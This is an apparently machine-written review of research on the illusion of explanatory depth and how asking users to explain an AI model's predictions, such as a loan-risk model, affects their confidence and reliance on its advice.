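# Asking people to explain an AI model's reasoning as a check on overconfident understanding

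## What users think they understand about an AI model

People who use an AI model often believe they understand it better than they do. For example, a lender might see that a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 40 percent. The screen highlights the details that affected the score, with two late payments in dark red, a short credit history in paler red, and a steady salary in blue. After a few seconds, the lender feels she knows how the model decides. But when a colleague asks how the score would change if the applicant had four late payments and a higher salary, she can only guess.

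The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to believe one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University coined the term in 2002, after experiments in which people lost some confidence in their understanding of everyday objects, such as zippers, when they tried to write out how the objects work. For this reason, the proposed check asks AI users to write down how a model arrived at a score before they act on it.

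### Three kinds of understanding

The lender may think she understands any of three things. The first is how the model works in general: which details it uses, whether each raises or lowers the score, and whether it weighs them the same way for everyone. The second is why it gave this applicant 40 percent. The third is something about lending itself, such as why a short credit history goes with default. She could be right that the late payments raised this score but wrong about how late payments affect scores in general. She could also understand the model and still be wrong about lending, because the model may rely on a pattern in its data that has little to do with why borrowers stop paying.

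People using a chatbot usually focus on the subject they are asking about rather than on the model. Someone who asks why interest rates affect small firms and gets several fluent paragraphs is more likely to overrate her grasp of economics than her grasp of the chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that neatly structured, confident answers make users feel the issue is already clear, so they look for less outside verification. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

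An explanation can cover one output of a model (a local explanation) or the model's behaviour as a whole (a global explanation). The shading on the lender's screen is a local explanation. A chart ranking the details the model relies on most across all applicants would be global, and she could not learn from it why this applicant scored 40 percent.

People mistake an explanation of one of a model's outputs for an account of how the model works in general. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant studied three local explanations of one applicant's score. All nine correctly read from a bar chart which details had mattered most and whether each had counted for or against the applicant. Four also thought the bars showed what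 would happen if one of those details changed, which such bars cannot establish. Another explanation showed curves of how this applicant's score would change as a single detail varied, and all nine assumed that the curves applied to other applicants too. The researchers deliberately asked some questions that the explanation on the screen could not answer, and people feel pressed to give some answer in an interview, so the interviews are better evidence of how people go wrong than of how often they do.

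### Felt understanding and tested understanding

The simplest way to find out what people think they understand is to ask them to rate their own understanding, usually from 1 to 7. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used a five-point scale, on which people marked how far they agreed with "I understand how the model works". The 128 participants saw seven charts that explained a model's predictions, once with the chart alone and once with a text beside it written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. The gain was about the same for local charts as for global ones, which is odd if we take the ratings at face value, because the statement was about how the model works and a local chart covers only one case. The researchers did not test what participants had understood, so nobody can tell how much of the gain reflected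 better understanding.

A test of understanding needs a task that people can fail. The usual one is forward simulation, in which the user predicts what the model will output for a new case. The colleague's question about four late payments was an informal version of it. The ideal version in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) adds a confidence rating and the participant's reasons for each prediction, so that researchers can see whether people are surest where they are right. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, the field that builds such explanations.)

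People's ratings of how well they understand an AI model often don't match their results on tests of that understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies of AI explanations and concluded that explanations make people feel they understand more but have mixed effects on tested understanding. Michael Chromik and colleagues had already looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read explanations of a loan-risk model.

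Rong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that forward simulation is a fair test only if the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. For larger models, researchers ask easier questions, such as which inputs the model uses or whether raising one of them raises the model's score. A poor simulation score alone does not show that a user has an illusion of understanding, because she may know that she cannot predict the model. She has the illusion only if she also rates her understanding highly.

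A common account of this overconfidence is that people mistake familiarity with a thing for knowledge of how it works. AI explanations add to the problem because they are simplifications that leave out facts readers need to see where the explanations stop applying. Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations" and found that participants unknowingly filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Extra information did not help much. When the nine participants saw all three explanations side by side, several held on to the one they found most intuitive and treated the others as confirmation.

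### Why it might matter for reliance

An inflated sense of understanding matters because it may affect how people rely on AI advice. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code that has a security hole. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when the lender turns away an applicant whom the model correctly rated as safe. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, the lender follows the model's sound warnings but overrules it when a clerical error has put someone else's late payments on an applicant's file. All three terms describe behaviour, which can differ from trust, an attitude. People who are short of time, for instance, can act on advice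 they do not much trust.

Overconfidence could lead to overreliance. A lender who thinks she knows how the model decides will also think she would notice if it went wrong, so she stops checking. Consistent with this, Truss and colleagues found that trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01 as self-rated understanding increased. In their analysis, the increase in self-rated understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. They acknowledge that their design cannot show that one caused the other, and they did not measure reliance.

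But overconfidence can also make people rely on a model too little. Ibrahim and colleagues count people's overestimates of their own abilities among the causes of underreliance, since someone sure of her own judgement sees less need for advice. Lowering her confidence could therefore lead her to check the model more carefully, or to decide that she is in no position to question it.

Two recent experiments address the first half of this worry, that explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Participants decided alone, then saw the model's verdict and could change their minds. One group saw only the verdict. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the details that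 mattered most and a tool for changing the application to see what the model would then decide. Three more groups got the same five kinds of explanation through a chat. The first chat had fixed menus, the second also brought up the details on which participants had based their first decisions, and the third ran on GPT-4 and took questions in the user's own words. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after they had registered their plan.

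Every participant committed to an answer first, so He and colleagues could see what people did when the model disagreed with them. The figures are averages per person.

| What the group saw | Switched to the model when it was right | Kept own answer when the model was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with menus | 60% | 23% | 67% |
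| Chat with menus and the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat on GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Explanations moved people toward the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The firm result is in the second column of percentages, where every group with explanations gave up right answers more often than the group without them, and the GPT-4 chat was also clearly worse than the dashboard. In the first column, only the chat with menus stood out from the verdict-only group, and the evidence for that difference missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Spending more time did not keep people from giving up right answers, since the GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on average, against 22 for the verdict-only group.

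The last column implies that a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 percent, better than any group. When a model is more accurate than its users, accepting all its verdicts works fairly well on average, even though it means accepting all its mistakes. Any remedy that makes people more sceptical will lower their scores unless it makes them sceptical of the verdicts that are wrong.

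He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth lies behind the overreliance they saw, but they inferred this from correlations and did not measure it directly. No participant tried to explain the model and then rated their understanding again. Participants who felt that they understood the influential details better were less likely to keep a right answer (a correlation of −0.29) and no more accurate (0.05), which looks like an illusion. Yet higher scores on the study's objective measure of understanding went with a similar loss of right answers (−0.30), though also with higher accuracy (0.33). That measure compared the three details that a participant named as most important to her own decision with the details that mattered most to the model. A person who simply copied the model's priorities would have scored well, so it is hard to separate understanding from deference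 with this measure.

He and colleagues also write in their abstract that the chat interface can give users a better understanding than the dashboard. But they found no significant difference in self-rated understanding between the two, and the GPT-4 group did worst on the objective measure.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In their experiment, 320 people each made 20 judgements, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, supplied a prediction every time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a short argument for it written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers measured accuracy,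 how often people followed the prediction, response time, and whether people were more confident on the judgements they got right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone. Persuasive explanations showed a weaker trend in the same direction, but extreme ones did not continue it, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

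The two experiments used different tasks and interfaces but found much the same pattern, in which people accepted more of the model's answers without making better decisions. They do not support each other on the cause. Marusich and colleagues found no sign that explanations upset the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, which is weak evidence against the idea that overconfidence drives the extra reliance. But they asked how sure people were of each decision, and a lender can be unsure about one applicant while still believing that she knows how the model works. They did not measure either perceived or actual understanding. They also did not record what participants would have answered unaided, so they could not distinguish people whom the model swayed from people who already agreed with it. Both teams used OpenAI models that have since been surpassed by newer ones.

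### Asking for an explanation

Neither experiment required participants to put their understanding of the model into words. An explanation prompt is a request that the user explain how a model works or why it gave an output. In self-explanation, the user explains this to herself, in speech or writing, and no one checks the result. For example, the lender might type two sentences on why the applicant scored 40 percent and then make her decision. In teach-back, the user gives her explanation to a person or program that checks and corrects it.

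Checking users' explanations could matter a good deal. The nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed explained the curves fluently but incorrectly, and an explanation that comes easily may not lower anyone's confidence. Self-explanation, if it works, helps people notice gaps in their own understanding. A user who is confident in a misreading may need someone else to point it out.

Before anyone adds such prompts to a lender's screen, three questions need answers. Does explaining an AI model lower people's confidence in their understanding of it, as it does with zippers? If so, do those people make better decisions about which advice to accept, or do they only become more hesitant or more deferential? And how much time and effort does explaining take, and how much good advice does it lead users to reject?

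## Why trying to explain something lowers confidence in understanding it

The best evidence on why trying to explain something lowers confidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, which did not involve AI, and from the psychology studies that followed them. The reason matters to designers of explanation prompts because it affects how much the user has to write and what sort of doubt she ends up with.

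### How Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a 7-point scale by having them read sample explanations of how a crossbow works, which showed how much a person at 1, 4 or 7 could say. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of memory and the illusion, describes a version in which participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students.

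Each participant then wrote explanations of four of the items, giving every step in order and how each caused the next, and rated their understanding of those items again. Next they answered a diagnostic question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to open a lock without the key, and rated themselves a third time. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how well they had understood the item before reading the explanation and how well they understood it afterward.

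People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write an explanation and rose again after they read the expert's. The rise suggests that the fall was not just due to tiredness or gloom, which would have given people no reason to raise their ratings.

Wilson planned the two experiments in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* using an earlier study at Lehigh University, in which 51 people explained five devices. Their ratings of their own understanding fell clearly for four of the devices. The drop ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition system, so estimates of the effect's size depend on which devices researchers choose.

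Rozenblit and Keil also ran the procedure on knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), procedures (such as cooking pasta) and stories (such as film plots). *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the drop in confidence was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for mechanisms. People who were overconfident in general should have overrated all of these kinds of knowledge, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more specific than overconfidence. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) found the illusion in second and fourth graders as well.

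People can test whether they know a fact more quickly than whether they understand a mechanism. A woman who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can try to name it and find out at once. She has no such quick test for a zipper. She can see the teeth and the slider and knows what a zipper is for, and according to Rozenblit and Keil, she can mistake that familiarity for knowing how it works. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, likewise traces this illusion of understanding to features of explanatory understanding that other kinds of knowledge lack.

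People also count what others know as their own. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told people about made-up natural phenomena without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon, but not when the scientists kept their explanation secret. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that being able to ask an AI questions could inflate people's sense of what they know in the same way. If so, a chatbot user would give her understanding a high first rating before reading any explanation.

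### What the attempt might do

The usual account is that explaining exposes missing steps. The lender starts to write how two late payments produced a 40 percent risk, gets as far as "late payments raise the score", and finds that she cannot say by how much or whether a steady salary offsets them. If this account is right, asking her for every step in order would work better than asking for the gist, because a one-line summary would not take her as far as the missing step.

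Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010), in *Missing the Trees for the Forest*, proposed that people overrate their understanding of an object because they think about it too abstractly. If they think of a zipper as "the thing that closes a jacket", there is nothing left to explain. Having to explain how it works makes them think about its parts. If this is right, a short prompt could work even if the user doesn't finish her answer, as long as it gets her thinking about particular parts and steps. Asking what happens to a credit score when one payment is late might be enough.

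Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016) asked people only to reflect on how well they could explain something, without writing anything, and found that their ratings of their understanding fell. If reflection is enough, a prompt could take a few seconds and require no written answer. Consistent with this, Rozenblit and Keil found a smaller drop among participants they had warned about a later test, according to a passage quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding*. The warning presumably made people more careful with their first rating.

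In Wilson's summary of Johnson and colleagues' work, people's ratings of their understanding fell less after reflection than after writing an explanation. Reflection also lowered ratings more for a complex device such as a vacuum cleaner than for a simple one such as Velcro, while complexity made little difference when people wrote explanations. People who only reflect may be judging by how complicated the thing looks. An AI model looks complicated to most people, so reflection might work fairly well for AI models, but this is a guess. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility that much of the drop after reflection comes simply from rating a second time.

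If missing steps cause the drop in confidence, people whose explanations have more gaps should lose more confidence. Wilson tested this with 69 students at Lehigh, who rated their understanding of twelve household devices and then explained six of them. The students estimated what percentage of a full explanation they had produced. Research assistants also counted the causal links in each explanation, places where one part acts on another.

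Both measures predicted the drop. For every ten percentage points more complete a student judged an explanation, her rating fell by about a third of a point less. Each extra causal link reduced the drop by a further 0.08 points. This supports the missing-steps account, but the students judged completeness after rating their understanding again, so one feeling of failure could have lowered both answers. The count of links avoids this problem, but it did not reliably predict the drop in the final analysis of Wilson's second, larger experiment.

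The assistants also counted links without checking that they were true. A student who wrote a fluent but mistaken account of how a toaster works, much as Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did of the credit-score curves, would have scored well and, on this evidence, kept more of her confidence. Making a user write more does not help if she can keep adding plausible steps.

### Doubt that spreads to other things

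If explaining a zipper exposes gaps in what someone knows about zippers, it should not affect how well she thinks she understands snow. Meyers and colleagues tested this in three experiments with online participants in the United States and Canada. They asked participants to rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were devices, such as a zipper, a helicopter and a piano key. In the third, they were a zipper, a speedometer, snow, earthquakes, and the effects of immigration and of trade with China.

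The second and third experiments also had a comparison group that explained nothing. Those participants typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom, which was shown as an image so that they could not paste it.

| Experiment | What people rated | Number of people | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thing they explained | 240 | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The five other things | 240 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
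| 2 | The thing they explained | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The five other things | 156 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying text | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The thing they explained | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The five other things | 119 | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

After people tried to explain one thing, their ratings of how well they understood other things fell at least as much as their ratings for the thing they had explained. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining something else lowers ratings more, since the pattern varied from item to item. In the first experiment they also asked how alike the devices were, and similarity did not predict how much explaining one device lowered ratings for another.

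The copying group's ratings also fell, and once we subtract that drop, the effects of explaining are modest. In the second experiment, explaining a device lowered its rating by 0.17 points more than copying did, a difference that barely passed a lenient statistical test. In the third, the extra drop for the thing explained was only 0.06 points. The extra drop for the other five things was more consistent, at 0.25 points in the second experiment and 0.27 in the third. On these figures, the more reliable effect of explaining one thing is a slight loss of confidence about the others.

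Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations of why failing to explain one thing lowers confidence in understanding others. People may have a separate illusion about each thing, and one failure makes them doubt the rest. Or they may have a single general overconfidence, which any failure reduces. Telling these apart would require a kind of knowledge that people do not overrate. An unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson tried something close to this and found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings for other things by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so it is unclear what gap in their knowledge they discovered. But the study had no group that explained nothing, so some or all of the drop may have come from rating things twice.

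Wilson's first experiment showed a similar but larger spread among household devices. When students rated all twelve devices again, including the six they had not explained, the average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. The averages Wilson reports imply a drop of about half a point for the explained devices and nine-tenths of a point for the others. Wilson calls this an overgeneralisation.

The order of the task may account for part of the difference, though. Students rated each explained device again right after explaining it, but rated the others again only at the end, when they had attempted six explanations and had failed more often. Because everyone in the experiment wrote explanations, Wilson cannot say how far ratings would have fallen if students had written none.

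Losing confidence in this way can help or harm an AI user. A lender who finds a particular gap, such as not knowing how the model weighs salary against late payments, knows what to check. If she only becomes less sure of herself, she does not know what to check, and she may also doubt her own judgement of applicants, which she needs to catch the model's mistakes. The Meyers laboratory has evidence that this sort of doubt makes people defer to experts. In a 2020 study, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus of economists than towards the same consensus among members of the public. The same thing happened when they had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists about economics is sensible, but the same doubt could lead a lender who treats the model as the expert to accept its errors.

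### How long the doubt lasts

Meyers and colleagues expected the effect to be short-lived but did not measure how long it lasts. Wilson measured this in a second experiment. In the first session, 143 students rated the same twelve devices and explained six of them. Seven to ten days later, 133 of the students returned, rated those twelve devices and six new ones, and explained half of each set.

The students' ratings for the devices they had explained fell in the first session, as expected. By the second session, these ratings had risen a little but were still well below their starting level. Wilson left out ratings for any device that a student had looked up in the meantime, so new learning does not explain the result. Explaining again lowered ratings slightly further. Ratings fell from 3.13 to 2.93 for devices that students had already explained, and from 3.04 to 2.70 for devices that they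 had earlier rated but not explained.

Some of a prompt's effect carries over to the next week, so it might not have to appear before every decision. The evidence that this doubt also spreads to new things is weaker. At the start of the second session, the students rated their understanding of the six new devices as low as their understanding of the old ones, and Wilson takes this as a sign that their caution had spread. But the new devices included an air conditioner and a humidifier, which people may find harder to understand than a zipper or a ballpoint pen. To tell these explanations apart, Wilson would have needed a group that rated the new devices without taking part the week before.

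Students who thought their explanations were less complete lost more confidence in the first session, but they also regained more of it over the following week. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger loss of confidence lasts longer.

### Other reasons a rating might fall

People tend to rate themselves higher the first time than on later occasions, even if nothing happens in between, so a lower second rating does not prove that someone has discovered her ignorance. In Meyers and colleagues' experiments, the copying groups' ratings fell by 0.19 and 0.15 points, about half of the drop among explainers in the second experiment. Any study that compares ratings before and after an explanation, without a group that does something else in between, will overstate the explanation's effect. Rozenblit and Keil's comparison with procedures partly guards against this problem, because a general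 tendency to give lower second ratings should have lowered the ratings for procedures too.

Regression to the mean could also explain the lower ratings. If someone's first rating is unusually high by accident, her next is likely to be closer to her average. Wilson argues that the low ratings a week later rule this out, but ratings that fell after an accidentally high first one would also stay low. A better answer is that some first ratings are accidentally too low, so the errors should roughly cancel out across a group unless the researchers choose people or devices because their first ratings were high. Neither Wilson nor Meyers and colleagues did that. Wilson swapped which devices each group explained, and Meyers and colleagues assigned them at random. A comparison group also helps, since its ratings would regress in the same way.

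Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone asked the same question twice may assume that her first answer was too high. The copying group was also asked twice, which controls for that assumption but not for the embarrassment of having just written a poor explanation for a stranger to read. The comparison with procedures is again the better control for embarrassment, because people there wrote an account for the same researchers and their ratings did not fall.

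When explaining one thing lowers people's confidence about other things, it is harder to rule out that they are giving the ratings they think the researcher wants. Meyers and colleagues put all six second ratings on one page, and Wilson objects that this invites people to compare them. Meyers and colleagues point out that people who explained a speedometer, or how snow forms, rated their understanding of that thing higher afterwards and of everything else lower. They argue that people trying to please the researcher would have moved all their ratings the same way. This rules out only the simplest version of the problem, since someone pleased with her account of a speedometer could still have marked the rest down to seem modest.

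Dropouts could also exaggerate the drop in confidence. In both experiments with a copying group, fewer people finished in the explaining group than in the copying group (156 against 172, and 119 against 145). Some participants probably quit when they saw that they had to write an explanation. If they were people who seldom question what they know, the remaining explainers would have been unusually ready to doubt themselves. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more dropouts but smaller effects. But that experiment also changed the topics, so it is a weak test.

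The most interesting rival explanation is that people change what they mean by "understand". A person asked how well she understands a Bluetooth speaker may think of pairing it with her phone. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes this as a confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce what it does. After writing out a chain of causes, she knows the question was about the parts, and her rating falls because she is answering a different question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also argue that people misread the first question.

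The crossbow training guards against this by showing people what a rating of 7 requires before they rate anything. Meyers and colleagues left it out of their first experiment. In the second, they told people before both sets of ratings that understanding meant being able to say "precisely how each step causes the next step". Ratings still fell after people explained something, so a change in what people took "understanding" to mean cannot fully explain the drop.

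But the first ratings were also lower in the second experiment, at about 3.5 for the same six devices, compared with 3.99 in the first. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different groups of people at different times. Still, the clearer instructions may have lowered confidence by about half a point before anyone explained anything, which is more than explaining a device lowered its rating in either experiment. Whether that drop corrected an illusion depends on what people meant by their first ratings. A lender who says she understands a score may mean only that she can read the screen, and she may be right about that. Asking her instead whether she could say how each detail changes the score might lower her rating without her writing an explanation.

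## Asking users to explain a predictive model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) applied Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI model. The study tested whether people without technical training would overrate their understanding of the model after seeing explanations of its individual predictions, and whether examining that understanding would lower their ratings. Writing an account of the model clearly lowered ratings in only one of the two groups of participants. Participants in both groups lowered their ratings after learning how poorly they had predicted the model's outputs.

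### The lending model and its explanations

Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform where individuals lend money to one another. A random forest model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A random forest is a set of decision trees (easy-to-follow flowcharts of simple questions) that each learn from a random selection of the borrower's details and then vote on the answer. This forest had 100 trees, too many for a person to follow at once, and was right on 83 percent of the loan requests that the researchers had held back to test it.

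The researchers also kept the model small by giving it only seven details about each applicant, such as gender, number of dependents and whether the credit report had a black mark. Each detail had two to four possible values. That allows 384 combinations, so a table of 384 rows could list every prediction the model could make.

Participants saw explanations based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. Here the result is the gap between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction for everyone, 32 percent, and the contributors are the applicant's details. In effect, the method reveals the details to the model one at a time and measures how far each one moves the prediction. Because this can depend on which details came before, the method averages over every possible order. That average is the detail's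 Shapley value, and the values for all the details add up exactly to the gap.

Suppose a simpler model uses only a black mark and a rural address, and its average prediction is 30 percent. The black mark alone raises the prediction to 60 percent, the address alone leaves it at 30, and the two together raise it to 70. The mark adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. The address adds either 0 or 10, so its value is 5. The average and the two values add up to the prediction (30 + 35 + 5 = 70), but a lender who sees only the 35 can't tell that a black mark raises the prediction more when the address is rural.

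Chromik and colleagues presented the values as a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked details that raised the risk, blue cells marked details that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger effects. Participants could hover over a cell to see the number, load 16 new requests, or enter an imaginary applicant and see what the model predicted.

### What the participants did

The researchers ran the study twice. In the moderated version, 40 people recruited through a university mailing list took part over video calls with a moderator, who answered questions. In the online version, 107 people with university degrees took part on their own through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants.

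The researchers first explained what the ratings meant, as Rozenblit and Keil had done with the crossbow. A 1 meant being able to name the details the model uses and what it predicts. A 4 meant knowing which details matter more than others. A 7 meant knowing how much each value moves the prediction and how the values affect one another. This scale makes it harder to argue that people who gave themselves a 5 meant only that they could read the screen.

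Online participants first spent five minutes on 16 predictions with no explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes. Next, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions in general, guided by three questions. They then took an eight-question test. In six questions, they estimated the model's prediction for a new applicant to the nearest fifth of the scale, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants the model would rate as the most or least risky. Finally, participants saw their answers next to the model's, with explanations for each case and their score out of eight. They rated their understanding after every stage.

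| When people rated their understanding | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

### Why writing worked in only one group

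Writing an explanation lowered the average self-rating by 0.65 points in the moderated group, where 19 of the 40 people lowered their ratings. In the online group, the average fell by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant, and 27 of the 107 people lowered their ratings. In Meyers and colleagues' experiments, the comparison groups' ratings fell about as much after they copied out text.

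Chromik and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. On average, moderated participants spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 10.9 minutes writing, while online participants spent 3.8 and 6.7 minutes. On this view, people who skim the explanations and write quickly don't notice the gaps in their understanding.

That may be right, but the study can't establish it, because the groups differed in other ways too. The moderated participants were mostly young people from one university's mailing list. They could ask questions, and they knew someone was watching, which may have made them more modest. The evidence would be stronger if, within one group, the people who spent the longest writing lost the most confidence, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

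The groups also differed in that online participants rated themselves before seeing any explanations and again just before writing, while moderated participants rated themselves for the first time just before writing. First ratings tend to run high, so some of the moderated participants' drop could have happened without any writing. If this effect was as large as in Meyers and colleagues' copying groups, it would account for about a quarter of the drop.

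The length of the explanation may also matter. A full explanation of this model would give the effect of each of 17 values and say how they combine, which would not fit into 100 words. A participant could fill the space with the three or four patterns she remembered and stop before she reached one she couldn't explain. Six participants thought aloud in moderated sessions, and some of them did write from memory, recalling the colours on the screen and rules of thumb they had made up while exploring. One such rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, left out gender, which also affected those predictions.

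All six realised that the details interact, but they often misjudged how much. Some also assumed that each detail would affect risk in only one direction, so that having more dependents would always raise it or always lower it. When they found cases that broke this pattern, they called the model illogical. This might be one way people protect their confidence, because a lender who blames the model for a surprising prediction has no reason to doubt her own account of it.

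### What the test results did

The prediction test barely changed how well people thought they understood the model. Ratings rose slightly in the moderated group and stayed level online, and neither change was significant, probably because participants didn't yet know whether their predictions were right. Online participants were more confident in their answers than those in the moderated group, although their answers were slightly worse.

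Self-ratings fell after people saw their results, by 0.99 points online and 0.37 in the moderated group. Online, 72 of the 107 people lowered their ratings at this stage. Both groups ended at about 3.7, although writing had already caused most of the drop in the moderated group and almost none of it online. People who give a writing prompt little attention, as many users of a real lending tool would, may therefore need to see their mistakes before they doubt themselves.

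The test scores suggest that some doubt was warranted. On average, moderated participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their predictions were also closer than guesses, missing by an average of 1.07 fifths of the scale in the moderated group and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing. So people had learned something about the model, though much less than a 4.75 implies.

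But seeing their results may also have made some people doubt themselves too much. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right still lowered their ratings on average, although five is far above chance and nearly twice the group's average. They saw their scores without being told what a good score was, and five out of eight looks poor to someone who expected eight. In the moderated group, people who got four right did not lower their ratings. A tool that reports a user's score could also show how other people did.

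Whether the online result counts as an illusion of explanatory depth is also debatable. Chromik and colleagues predicted that ratings would fall after an examination of people's understanding, and they count the whole fall, from the end of exploration to the test results, as evidence for the illusion. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people lost confidence when they tried to explain. The online participants stayed confident after trying to explain and lost confidence when they learned that their predictions were wrong. This shows that they had overestimated how well they could predict the model, but most people who do badly on a test rate their ability lower afterwards, whatever the subject.

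Rozenblit and Keil's participants raised their ratings of their own understanding after reading an expert's explanation. Chromik and colleagues' participants saw explanations of the test cases along with their mistakes, and their ratings fell. These participants may have understood the model better by then than at any earlier point, but the researchers didn't test them again.

In the moderated group, 85 percent of participants agreed that the exercise had helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69 percent of online participants. One participant who thought aloud said that with another round he would understand the model much better.

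The study's main gap is that no group rated their understanding again without having explained anything, so we can't know exactly how much of any drop came from the writing. Everyone also wrote before taking the test, so we can't tell whether writing improved their predictions. The model was tiny by current standards, and the participants were educated people with little knowledge of AI; loan officers or doctors might reason differently. Participants also made no lending decisions with the model's help, so we don't know whether those who lost confidence would have relied on it more wisely.

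### Explaining a person's decisions and an algorithm's

Two teams have asked whether people overrate their understanding of algorithms as much as their understanding of human experts. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments with about 400 people each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Half the participants considered how a judge evaluates whether a prisoner would reoffend, how a recruiter evaluates a video interview, or how a radiologist looks for osteoarthritis in a scan. The other half considered how an algorithm does the same job.

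Half of the people in each condition explained the decision process in detail and then rated how well they understood it. The other half gave their rating first and explained afterwards, so both halves did the same amount of work and neither had more reason to quit. Everyone rated their understanding only once, which avoids the problem of inflated first ratings that affects Chromik and colleagues' study.

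| Decision | Who made it | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Video interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Video interview | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Scan for osteoarthritis | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scan for osteoarthritis | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

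Trying to explain lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood both human decision-makers and algorithms, but the drop for algorithms was only about a third to a little over half as large. Much of the gap comes from the starting ratings. Participants felt they understood the judge, the recruiter and the radiologist much better than the algorithms, and trying to explain brought most of the ratings down to about 3.

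The prompt's wording may have made the drops larger. It began "If you know it" and asked people to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain something, which suggests that there will be gaps. A prompt on a lender's screen that only asks why an applicant scored 40 percent might lower ratings less.

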